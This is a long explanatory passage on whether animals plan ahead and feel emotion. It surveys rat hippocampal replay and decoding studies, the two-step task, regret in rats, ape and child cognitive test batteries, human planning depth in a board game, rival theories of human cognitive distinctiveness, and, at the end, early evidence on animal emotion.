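| Behaviour | Time between preparing and acting |
|---|---|
| Orangutans' evening calls | About 19 to 22 hours |
| Taï chimpanzees' nests | One night |
| Santino's stone piles | Several hours |
| Santino's first hay heap | 20 to 60 minutes |
| Tools brought to termite nests | Not recorded |
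| Captive apes saving tools | 1 to 14 hours |
| Captive ravens saving stones and tokens | 15 minutes to 17 hours |

A longer interval isn't always better evidence of planning, since habits last too. A night's sleep helps show that an animal isn't just continuing what it was doing, but the animal might wake up with the same goal it had the night before without ever having imagined the next day.

None of these animals clearly prepared for anything beyond the next day, whereas people save for retirement. But experimenters choose how long to make an animal wait, and observers would find a longer plan very hard to recognise. If an orangutan set off towards a tree that would bear fruit in a fortnight, he would probably seem to be wandering.

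## Brain recordings from animals facing a choice

We can't tell from an orangutan's evening call whether he is thinking about the next day's route. But with electrodes in an animal's brain, researchers can sometimes work out which place its brain activity corresponds to, even when the animal is somewhere else. Most of these recordings come from rats, and many come from the hippocampus, a region critical for remembering events and navigating.

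### Place cells and decoding

Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. In a rat's arena, one cell might fire near the door and another in the far corner. Researchers record many of these cells while the rat moves around and work out how often each one fires in each spot. They can then estimate the rat's position from the firing alone, a method called decoding.

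Decoding often relies on Bayes' rule, which also gave the odds in the example of chimpanzees and boxes. Suppose that when a rat is near the door, cell A fires an average of 2 times in a fifth of a second and cell B fires an average of 0.2 times. In the corner, the averages are reversed. During one fifth of a second, A is silent and B fires twice. If the cells fire at random around these averages, and both spots were equally likely beforehand, the rat is 100 times as likely to be in the corner as near the door.

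Suppose the decoded position is the corner, but a camera shows that the rat is near the door. Its hippocampus may be representing the corner, or the firing may just be noise, since a decoder always outputs some position. Researchers therefore look for decoded positions that form a smooth path. They then shuffle the data, for example by swapping the cells' identities, to see how often such a path appears by chance.

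### Sweeps at a choice point

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a junction, the position decoded from their brain activity moved ahead of them, first down one arm of the maze and then down the other. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes the experiments. Six rats learned a maze with four T-junctions in a row, and two learned a simpler maze with one junction, where a tone signaled which side had food.

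The sweeps tended to occur when a rat hesitated and looked one way and then the other. They also varied with the task and with how much experience the rat had. We would expect this if the rat were comparing its options, but it doesn't show that the rat used the sweeps to choose.

Later recordings make a simple link between sweeps and choices look unlikely. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that hippocampal activity alternated between representing two upcoming paths at eight cycles a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the junction but did not seem to directly control which path they took. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* reports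 that as rats learned where a reward was, the paths decoded from their place cells reached further ahead of them on both correct and incorrect trials.

These results are weaker evidence against planning than they may seem. Someone comparing two routes also has to think about the one she rejects, and people who plan still make mistakes.

### Sequences that run to a remembered goal

Brain activity is easier to link to behaviour when an animal has many possible destinations. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, put four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 wells, and recorded 103 to 250 cells at a time. A rat first had to search for liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day and moved the next day. For the first 19 trials each day, the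 unpredictable well was always a new one, so every trip home was a new combination of start and goal.

While the rats stood still, the decoded position often moved across the arena in about a tenth of a second, along a path between 40 centimetres and 2 metres long. Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 of these sequences, each with at most a 2% probability of arising by chance in their shuffled data. When a rat was away from home, the sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other well. Time spent at the home well couldn't explain this, because the sequences did not end unusually often at places where the rats had spent longer.

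The sequences also matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken (*p* < 10⁻³⁰). The match to the future path held in the first 19 trials, when the routes were new. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences tended to follow that path instead, and home appeared in them less. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences weren't just tracing whatever lay in front of the animal.

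A habit of running a particular route can't easily explain these results, but the sequences might still accompany a decision without contributing to it. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments that tested this by using electrical stimulation to interrupt the bursts of activity in which such sequences occur. In awake animals, this impaired working memory (memory for what the animal had just done) but not memory for fixed facts about the task. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when the hippocampus isn't working. So the sequences aren't necessary for every new route, though they may matter more when the goal keeps moving, as it did in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena.

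### Whether replay serves planning or memory

Researchers call these fast sequences replay because many repeat paths the animal has already taken. In one of Johnson's examples, a rat sat at a feeder while its hippocampal activity traced a path through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds. Rats usually took 10 to 12 seconds to run the maze. Replay also occurs in sleep, when there is no choice to make, so some researchers think its main function is to maintain memories.

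One argument that replay involves planning is that it can go beyond experience. *Wandering tales* points out that some sequences follow paths through parts of a maze the rat never visited, and suggests that these could be imagined futures. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a 2026 review, adds that activity sometimes represents a path to something unpleasant just before the animal avoids that path.

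But the same review describes evidence against the idea that replay is used for planning. When researchers compared replay with both past and future behaviour, it tended to represent places where the animal had found rewards before and places it hadn't visited recently. It did not match the animal's next choice. One would expect this if replay protects memories that might otherwise fade.

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) presents a model in which replay is a kind of memory retrieval, and which can reproduce existing findings without assuming that replay exists to improve behaviour. Like the model of jays that lack foresight, this model shows only that another explanation is possible. The paper also leaves open the possibility that other parts of the brain sometimes use replay to make a choice.

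Replay could also improve later choices without being planning. After a bad meal at a restaurant, someone might go over it that evening and like the place less, then walk past it the next week without thinking about the meal. *Exploring replay*, a 2025 theoretical paper, treats replay of whole sequences as a way of optimising future behaviour. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, give some evidence for this view. They compared four models of how rats learned a maze over several days. In the best one, replay favoured events in which the reward differed from what the rat expected. The others had no replay, random replay or replay that favoured rewards. Recordings from the hippocampus and the ventral striatum, a region involved in evaluating rewards, showed a similar bias towards unexpected outcomes.

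Some replay doesn't involve the hippocampus. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, found that after mice learned a procedure, activity in the dorsal striatum replayed it. The content of this replay predicted how much the mice later improved. A pianist whose playing is surer after a night's sleep has improved in a similar way, without anything we would call planning.

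Given the recent evidence, it is unsafe to assume that replay in general is a sign of planning. The sequences Pfeiffer and Foster recorded are still more likely than most to reflect planning, because they predicted where a rat was about to go when it had to find a new route.

### Rats that control the code for a distant place

If replay runs automatically, a rat may have no more control over it than a person has over a dream. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (2023), Lai, Tanaka and colleagues tested whether rats can deliberately produce the brain activity that represents a distant place. A rat first ran on a ball to move through a virtual arena, where a tall column marked the place with a reward. After about 40 minutes, the researchers had enough data to train a decoder to infer the rat's location from its brain activity.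 They then disconnected the ball, so the rat could move through the arena only by producing the activity that represented other places.

Three rats learned to do this within a few sessions, and a fourth failed. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach the column, compared with 6.9 seconds when the ball worked. The researchers calculated that the same movements would have taken much longer to reach randomly chosen goals, so the rats weren't just wandering. The rats often ran anyway, but in 10 of 161 trials they reached the column while staying still.

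In a second task, the rat stayed in the middle of the arena and had to move a virtual object to the column and keep it there. In 34 of the 38 periods of at least eight seconds when the rat barely moved the ball, it was guiding the object or holding it at the goal. The brain activity in these periods was much slower than replay, and closer to the speed at which people imagine a scene.

The rats could see the column and got constant feedback on the screen, so they may have needed little memory or imagination. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, published in 2025, describes rats that learned to activate the code for a place the experimenters had chosen, with no specific cue reminding them of it. The decoded position usually jumped straight to the right area, and the rats adjusted when the experimenters picked another place. These studies are good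 evidence that rats have some control over which places their hippocampus represents. They don't show that rats use this control to decide where to go when no machine is rewarding them for it.

### Choosing from a model or from past rewards

Researchers can also look for planning by examining what a choice depends on. Those who study learning distinguish model-free choice, which repeats whatever has been rewarded, from model-based choice, which uses knowledge of what leads to what. Suppose a woman takes the train to Ashford, but it is diverted to Burley, where she finds an excellent bakery. Next time, she would take the Ashford train if her choice were model-free, but the Burley train if it were model-based, even though the Burley train has never brought her to the bakery.

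In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody gave rats a problem of this kind, called the two-step task. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues used it again with 19 rats in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022). A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. For some rats, the left choice port opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right outcome port 20% of the time, and the right choice port does the reverse. The rat then goes to whichever outcome port is open. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap from time to time without warning.

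Trials with an uncommon result are the most informative. Suppose the rat has no preference yet, so every port has a value of 0.5. It chooses left, the right outcome port opens, and it gets water. A model-free system raises the value of choosing left. With a learning rate of 0.5, that value moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, to 0.75.

In a model-based system, the reward raises the value of the right outcome port to 0.75. Miller and colleagues' model also lowers the value of the other outcome port by the same amount, to 0.25. The system then works out the value of each choice from where it usually leads:

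Value of a choice = (probability of left outcome × value of left outcome) + (probability of right outcome × value of right outcome)

For the left choice this is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.35. For the right choice it is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.65.

| | Value of choosing left | Value of choosing right | Best next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Model-free, after the trial | 0.75 | 0.5 | Left |
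| Model-based, after the trial | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |

All 19 rats showed the model-based pattern. They also tended to repeat their choices whatever happened, but adding model-free learning did not improve the description of their behaviour. The model-based pattern would be hard to explain with Lind's associative model, because in that model the value of choosing the right-hand option can't rise until the rat next chooses it.

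However, the links between the ports never changed for any one rat. With practice, a rat might learn the rule "if water comes by the unusual route, switch" and follow it without thinking about where each choice leads. Researchers could test this by swapping the links and letting the rat discover the change while no water is available. A rat that used a model should then adjust its choices at once, while a rat with a fixed rule would keep choosing wrongly.

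*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no evidence of the model-based pattern on a human version of the task, even in healthy volunteers. Those volunteers can plan, so an animal's failure to show the pattern is poor evidence that it can't.

Miller and colleagues also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps evaluate rewards. Cells there tracked how good an outcome port was likely to be, but only weakly tracked the values of the choices. Silencing the region changed the rats' behaviour as the researchers' model predicted it would if the silencing disrupted learning from results rather than choosing. The region seems to help rats compare what they got with what they expected.

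### Regret in rats

Regret also involves comparing what one got with what one could have got by choosing differently. In Scientific American's *Humans Aren't the Only Ones Sorry They Ate That*, Redish distinguishes regret from disappointment, in which things turn out worse than one hoped through no fault of one's own.

In 2014 Redish and Adam Steiner tried to produce regret in four rats. Each rat had an hour to run round a ring with four feeding sites, each with its own flavour. When the rat reached a site, the pitch of a tone indicated how long the wait for food would be, and the rat could stay or move on. Each rat had a fairly stable limit for each flavour, such as 15 seconds for its favourite, and usually refused longer waits.

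The researchers studied what happened when a rat skipped a short wait and then met a long one at the next site. They compared this with two situations that should have caused only disappointment. In one, the rat accepted the short wait before it met the long one. In the other, it skipped a long wait and then met another.

After skipping a short wait, the rats were more likely to look back towards the site they had left (*p* = 0.0004). Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum also resembled the activity when a rat arrived at that site. It resembled arriving more than eating, which fits evidence that people regret their actions more than the rewards they missed. The rats were also more likely to sit through the long wait, and then ate in about 15 seconds instead of the usual 25.

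The extra waiting is the weakest evidence. A rat that has just skipped a meal may be hungrier than one that has just eaten. Rats offered two long waits had also skipped a meal, so comparing against them deals with this problem, but the difference in waiting was then not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). Looking back is more convincing, though a rat might do it because it remembers a good offer, without recognising that it made a mistake.

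People given a similar task behaved differently from the rats. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people who had skipped a good offer were less likely to accept the bad one that followed or to pause over it. Both species reacted to the missed chance, but because their reactions differed, similarity to human behavior can't be the reason for calling the rats' reaction regret.

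If rats feel regret, that is a problem for any neat division between reason and emotion, because regret depends on judging one's own choice. It is less clear that the rats corrected themselves. After a poor decision, they accepted a wait they would normally refuse, much as a gambler tries to win back a loss. Learning to avoid such situations would be closer to self-correction, and *Mice learn to avoid regret* reports that mice do this. It is harder to tell whether either animal feels anything, since even a person's own report isn't proof of regret, according to Scientific American.

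### How far ahead rats look

The recordings and the two-step task together make it fairly likely that rats sometimes plan, at least over very short ranges. Pfeiffer and Foster's longest sequence covered two metres, and the rat set off soon afterwards. In the two-step task, the rat has to think at most two steps ahead. The 2025 study of the human version describes this as a prerequisite for more complex planning, which it tested with a four-in-a-row board game.

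Pfeiffer and Foster's rats also knew the arena well and had nothing in their way, so it is unclear whether such sequences could find a route around barriers. The rats in these experiments already wanted the chocolate or water, so none of the experiments tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. To plan for tomorrow, an animal would also have to remember its plan through many other activities. Since a sequence lasts only a tenth of a second, the animal would have to store the result.

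Representing a place, as a rat's hippocampus does with the home well, is different from reflecting on whether chocolate is worth the trip or whether the memory of the well is reliable. Decoding would have trouble detecting such reflection even if a rat were capable of it. Researchers can decode a distant place only because they have already recorded the rat's brain while the rat was there. To decode reflection the same way, they would first need to know of a time when the rat was reflecting.

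## Direct comparisons of humans and other animals, and rival explanations of the difference

We can't learn how much better people plan by comparing rats in a maze with people at a chessboard, because the problems are too different. Some researchers have therefore given several species the same tests. Scholars have also long disagreed about what made human minds distinctive, and most of the rival explanations treat planning as a result of something else.

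### The same tests for children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

The researchers were comparing two hypotheses. If humans just have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from each other, and other abilities grow out of these, young children should have done better only on the social tasks.

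| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

These scores support the second hypothesis, but the results varied between individual tasks. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to pull in food (74% against 23%), while children were better at using a noise to locate a reward (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may instead have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The biggest gap, in learning from a demonstration, was based on only three trials per child or ape.

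None of the 16 tasks required planning for later. The results count against the idea that toddlers are better than apes at everything, but they leave open whether humans have a special ability to plan.

Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. A later study is titled *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either these species are more alike in cognition than their brains suggest, or the battery is poor at detecting differences between them.

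### Whether the comparison is fair

The children had spent their lives among people who point at things, hand them things and show them how things work. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that this alone could explain the children's advantage on social tasks. They add that the children and apes in such studies differ in where they are tested, what experience they have had, how they are recruited, what procedure is used and how old they are (Herrmann's apes were between 3 and 21).

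One of their examples shows how distance can affect these comparisons. In an earlier study, about half of a group of one-year-olds stayed where they were and pointed at a toy they couldn't reach, while all the apes first moved as close as they could to the food they wanted. But the food was six metres away, and the toys were less than two. When Leavens and other researchers put food at distances more like those used with the children, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

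Rearing may matter even more. Leavens and colleagues note that an orangutan and a chimpanzee raised by people did about as well as young children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. They also cite a 2011 study by Jamie Russell and others, in which apes raised with rich human communication scored about as well on similar tasks as the children in Herrmann's study. Few apes are raised this way, so these results show what some apes can learn rather than what apes usually do.

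*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* reports that experimenters often play with children before a test to put them at ease, but seldom do this with apes. Herrmann and colleagues checked whether the apes were more nervous. They found that the children were shyer, and that boldness made no difference to social scores. This counts against nervousness as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effects of years of experience.

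The tie on the physical tasks is harder to dismiss, because most of these differences should have helped the children. But the children were toddlers, and most of the apes were much older. The children would soon improve, so the result describes an early stage of human development rather than adult ability.

### Self-control in 36 species

A planner often has to ignore something tempting in front of it. In 2014 Evan MacLean and his colleagues published tests of this ability in 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to reach into the side of an opaque cylinder for food. It then saw the food through a transparent cylinder and still had to reach into the side instead of bumping into the front. In the other, the A-not-B task, an animal found food in the same place several times, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place.

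Absolute brain size predicted success best, while social group size predicted little. Great apes had top scores on the cylinder task, but a later study, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, reports equally good results from birds with far smaller brains. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports the same for cats and also finds that the size of the apparatus affects scores.

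A reanalysis of MacLean's data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that only monkeys and apes performed better than chance on the A-not-B task. It concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to them. That is a broad conclusion for an analysis that seems to have included so few birds and rodents (three species of bird and one rodent).

These tasks also measure only a small part of what planning requires. The study of ravens and crows treats giving up a small reward now for a larger one later as much more demanding than not bumping into a cylinder. For similar reasons, *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that MacLean's results tell us little about how self-control evolved.

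### How far ahead people plan

Asking people how far ahead they think is unreliable, so researchers estimate it from their choices. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

Nobody can consider every line of play. With *K* options at each of *N* decisions there are *K* to the power *N* sequences, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. In this game there are already 36 × 35 × 34 = 42,840 ways to play the first three moves. The researchers therefore built a model that explores only promising lines. It begins by giving each position a rough score:

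Score = sum of (weight of each pattern × number of times it appears)

One pattern might be two pieces in a row with empty squares beside them. Suppose black has two good moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model starts with the better one and evaluates three replies by white, which would leave black with scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White will presumably choose the reply that is worst for black, so the first move is worth only 0.3. The second move now has the higher score, so the model searches that next.

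The model also drops lines that look bad and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. For each player, the researchers found the settings that best reproduced that player's moves. The player's planning depth is the length of the best line of play the model finds with those settings. This length includes both players' moves, so a depth of six means three of the player's own moves and three replies.

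With these settings the model predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. The squares it explored also resembled those that players looked at. When 30 people who knew the game tried to tell the model's play from human play, they were right only 55.4% of the time.

People planned an estimated four to six moves ahead, and this number increased with practice. Over five sessions, 30 players gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

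The figure of four to six probably overstates how far ahead players plan in detail. In the model, only the first few moves form a concrete plan, and a version that stopped searching once its choice was unlikely to change gave lower estimates. Players also reported looking less far ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in an old debate about whether experts search further or just recognise more patterns. The two may be connected, since players who see the important patterns at once have more time to look ahead.

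How many steps ahead people plan also depends on the problem. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people who are new to a game don't look far ahead. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people solved puzzles that required plans of one to eight steps, and mostly planned only as far as each puzzle required.

### Planning several steps in apes and monkeys

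Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that most planning tasks for animals are too simple to show how far ahead an animal can plan. Comparing the rats' two-step task with six-move planning in people therefore doesn't show that people plan three times as far ahead.

In 2013 Emma Tecwyn, Susannah Thorpe and Jackie Chappell gave orangutans and bonobos a harder problem, a box with food resting on one of several paddles. The apes did badly when they had to turn one or two other paddles first to prepare a path for the food. When they could start with the paddle that held the food, most managed sequences of up to three turns. The apes may have been able to work out only the next step, or they may have found it too hard to leave the food alone while they prepared the path.

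*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes an experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two of a puzzle box's three stages by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned all three. The children may have been better at copying, however, and not at planning. The paper also reports that wild animals rarely use one tool to make another. Doing so involves a plan inside a plan, as when a cook sharpens a knife before chopping an onion.

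A good test would give apes a task that can be made longer without becoming harder in other ways. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* describes a child-friendly version of the four-in-a-row game. An ape would need a simpler game, probably without an opponent, but the same method of fitting a model to its choices could work.

### Premack's eight abilities

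In a 2007 review, *Human and animal cognition*, the psychologist David Premack compared humans and animals on teaching, short-term memory, causal reasoning, planning, deception, transitive inference (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), theory of mind and language. For each claim that animals share an ability with us, he asked how the animal version differs. He concluded that in all eight cases the similarities were small and the differences large.

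Premack's main explanation was that an animal's ability usually serves a single goal, while people can use theirs for almost anything. Meerkats, for example, teach their young to handle scorpions but nothing else. A jay that could plan only when storing food would fit this pattern well. The ravens that saved bottle caps to trade fit it less well, because ravens don't barter in the wild. But their goal was still food, and a raven that planned for food, safety and company would be stronger evidence against Premack's explanation.

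His review describes a pattern but not its cause. The accounts below propose causes, and they lead to different predictions about planning.

### Relations and symbols

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that Darwin was wrong to call the difference between human and animal minds one of degree. They think only humans can reason well about relations between relations, such as seeing that a dog is to a kennel as a bird is to a nest. They compare this ability to the way a computer applies the same rule to symbols whatever they stand for. In their view, this difference affects nearly every part of the mind, and neither language nor culture fully explains it.

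If they are right, an animal might plan with the particular objects it knows but couldn't transfer the structure of a plan to a new kind of problem. A person who has organised a wedding can use much of the same plan for a conference. Some evidence supports this limit in animals. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe rooks and chimpanzees that learned to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. The animals succeeded with similar tubes, but not with ones that looked very different.

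Gentner and Christie (2008), in *Relational language supports relational cognition in humans and apes*, reply that words for relations help both humans and apes think about relations. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match one relation with another, and children under four often need to hear relational words to do so. Crows and their relatives have passed some versions of this matching test without any such tokens. These results make it hard to say that no other animal can match relations at all, though the simpler tests may require only noticing how varied a display looks.

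### Shared goals, language and culture

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks humans are special because of shared intentionality, which means forming goals and plans together as a "we". Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, each have to understand both roles. If he is right, people should be furthest ahead of apes at making joint plans. People who plan together also have to agree on what to do, which could explain why they exchange reasons, the practice that Schleihauf thinks makes human reasoning special.

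Others give more weight to what people learn from earlier generations. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) contrasts this with the idea that humans simply have more innate brainpower. On Henrich's view, a farmer can plan a year ahead partly because she has a calendar, a language with a future tense and her grandparents' knowledge of frosts. Without these, her planning should look much less remarkable. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

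Culture may also favour the evolution of greater intelligence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are fairly sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. In zoos, where their surroundings were much the same, the Sumatrans solved problems better and showed more inhibition. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to learn better on their own as well. But the study compared only two species, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

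Apes also learn from each other, so culture is not unique to humans. Human culture differs in how much it accumulates and perhaps in how people pass it on. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that apes teach explicitly. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a complaint that researchers demand proof that apes acquire customs by imitation or teaching but assume that people do.

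### Memory for sequences

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, propose a more basic difference: humans remember sequences of stimuli better than other animals do. They collected 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals had to tell one sequence from another. The animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with green then red, or with green then green. Some still made such mistakes after thousands of trials, while people learned similar tasks almost perfectly within tens of trials.

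Their explanation is that other animals don't store the order of events. Each event leaves a trace that fades. If a trace loses half its strength by the time the next light appears, a red light followed by a green one leaves a red trace of 0.5 and a green trace of 1. Showing green first reverses the strengths. The animal can learn to respond to this difference, but a long or bright red light would leave a stronger trace and could confuse it. A model built on this idea predicted the animals' scores to within about 6 percentage points on average.

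A plan is also a sequence, so this account predicts that animals will do badly at any plan that requires keeping several arbitrary steps in order. They could still perform a long chain of actions if each step prompted the next, as in Lind's model of the ravens.

Brain recordings from rats show activity in the hippocampus running through places in the right order. This seems to be a problem for this view, but places on a path have an order in space, which the rat doesn't have to memorise separately. Seed and Tomasello (2010) draw a similar contrast for primates, whose understanding of objects in space is much better established than their understanding of events in time.

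Macaques and crows have also learned some structured sequences of symbols, though the macaques needed more training than people did. This suggests the difference may be large but not absolute.

### Greater information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi think all these accounts mistake a result for the cause. They argue that humans evolved a greater capacity to store information and to pass it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that the other differences follow from this. By their figures, a person learns roughly 2,000 bits of information a day about the meanings of words from birth to adulthood, and probably no other animal learns nearly as much.

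This account predicts that other animals will have some success at everything people do, but will fail as the amount of information they must handle grows. The puzzle-box results fit this prediction well, as does the evidence that apes can save a tool for the next day but have not clearly shown longer plans. As with the ABAB pattern, a small difference in capacity could determine whether an animal can carry out a plan at all.

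But more capacity doesn't easily lead to longer plans. If a planner considers ten options at each step, looking one step further takes ten times as much work. A species with ten times our capacity that searched this way could plan only one step further than we could. Human planners must gain most of their advantage by ignoring bad options and grouping many small steps into one, such as "book the flight". Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that people need a large memory to learn which options to ignore. That seems plausible, but then experience and culture explain much of the human advantage.

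Herrmann's results are also hard to reconcile with Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that humans have more capacity in general, because the children tied with chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learning from others is harder than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. This is reasonable but needs testing, since few studies have compared species on both kinds of learning.

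There is some archaeological evidence on how long people have had this capacity. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that sequences of marks from about 40,000 years ago could carry about as much information as the earliest forerunners of cuneiform writing. If people had the capacity for written records tens of thousands of years before they kept any, that capacity can't fully explain what people can plan with such records.

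### The size of the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and self-control, so many researchers have asked whether it grew unusually large in humans. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) used brain scans to measure it in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*. They found that its share of the cortex is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques.

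Humans could have a larger prefrontal share of the cortex and still follow the general primate trend. If the prefrontal part grew 2.2 times whenever the whole cortex doubled in size, the primate with the biggest brain would also have the biggest prefrontal share, without any special change. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this view and say that the trend began in an ancestor we share with other apes. Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends, which affects its measured size.

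The relative size of a brain region would not settle whether only humans plan. A region that takes up the same share of the brain in humans as in other animals can still do more in humans if it has more cells or better connections. If the region did expand unusually in humans, the expansion might have served language or social life instead of planning.

### Whether planning is the root of the difference

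Some of the other differences seem to appear in childhood before planning does, whereas we might expect planning to appear early and the others to follow if it were their root. At two and a half, the children in Herrmann's study had been talking for about a year and were far ahead of apes on social tasks. Yet some chimpanzees cover both exits of the forked tube, which most children of that age fail to do.

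This is not conclusive, because the forked tube tests only one kind of planning, and abilities need not develop in the order in which they evolved. Foresight could also have helped culture grow. People who expect to need a tool again have a reason to keep and improve it, and a teacher has to think about what a pupil will need to know later.

Each of the rival accounts can explain why people plan better, while planning alone doesn't readily explain why toddlers are so good at learning from others or why people can learn tens of thousands of words. Human planning more likely results from several of the abilities these accounts propose working together, much as Laland and Seed suggest for human minds in general. The accounts also differ on what would help an ape plan. If memory is the obstacle, pictures showing the steps of a task in order should let the ape carry out longer plans. If the obstacle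 is reasoning about relations, the pictures should help with that task but not with a new one that has the same structure.

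## Evidence of emotion in animals

The claim also says that emotion does not distinguish human minds, because other animals have it too. Most of the researchers surveyed on animal emotions agreed, at least about mammals and birds, but the value of their opinions depends on the evidence, which comes from animals' expressions, electrical stimulation of their brains, their responses to ambiguous signals, and brain recordings. This is good evidence of emotion in the broad sense, but much weaker evidence of feeling.

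### Expressions and heart rates

In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Darwin looked for emotion in movements of the face and body. The Open University's *Living psychology* (2024) credits him with identifying the involuntary facial expressions of happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Athletes blind from birth made the same expressions after winning or losing at the 2004 Paralympic Games, and they can't have learned them by watching other people. If humans inherit these expressions, related species may well have inherited similar ones.

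Facial expressions are harder to compare between humans and distant relatives such as lizards, which have no eyebrows. Researchers can measure heart rates instead. When people handled iguanas, the animals' heart rates changed in a way that researchers interpreted as stress, while amphibians showed no such change. But exercise or excitement can also raise heart rate, so researchers can't tell from this measure alone which emotion an animal has, if any.

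The American neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2019), in *The Tricky Problem with Other Minds*, criticizes Darwin for relying on common sense and assuming that an animal has the same experience as a human in a similar situation. This is a fair criticism of what Darwin inferred about feelings, but it does less to weaken the case for emotion in animals, because expressions and bodily changes are part of what an emotion is.

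### Stimulating the brain

Jaak Panksepp, who coined the term "affective neuroscience", reports in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011) that electrically stimulating particular spots in an animal's brain sets off strong, unlearned emotional behaviour. The most effective spots are in ancient regions below the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Panksepp described seven emotional systems there: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. He capitalised the names to distinguish them from the everyday words.

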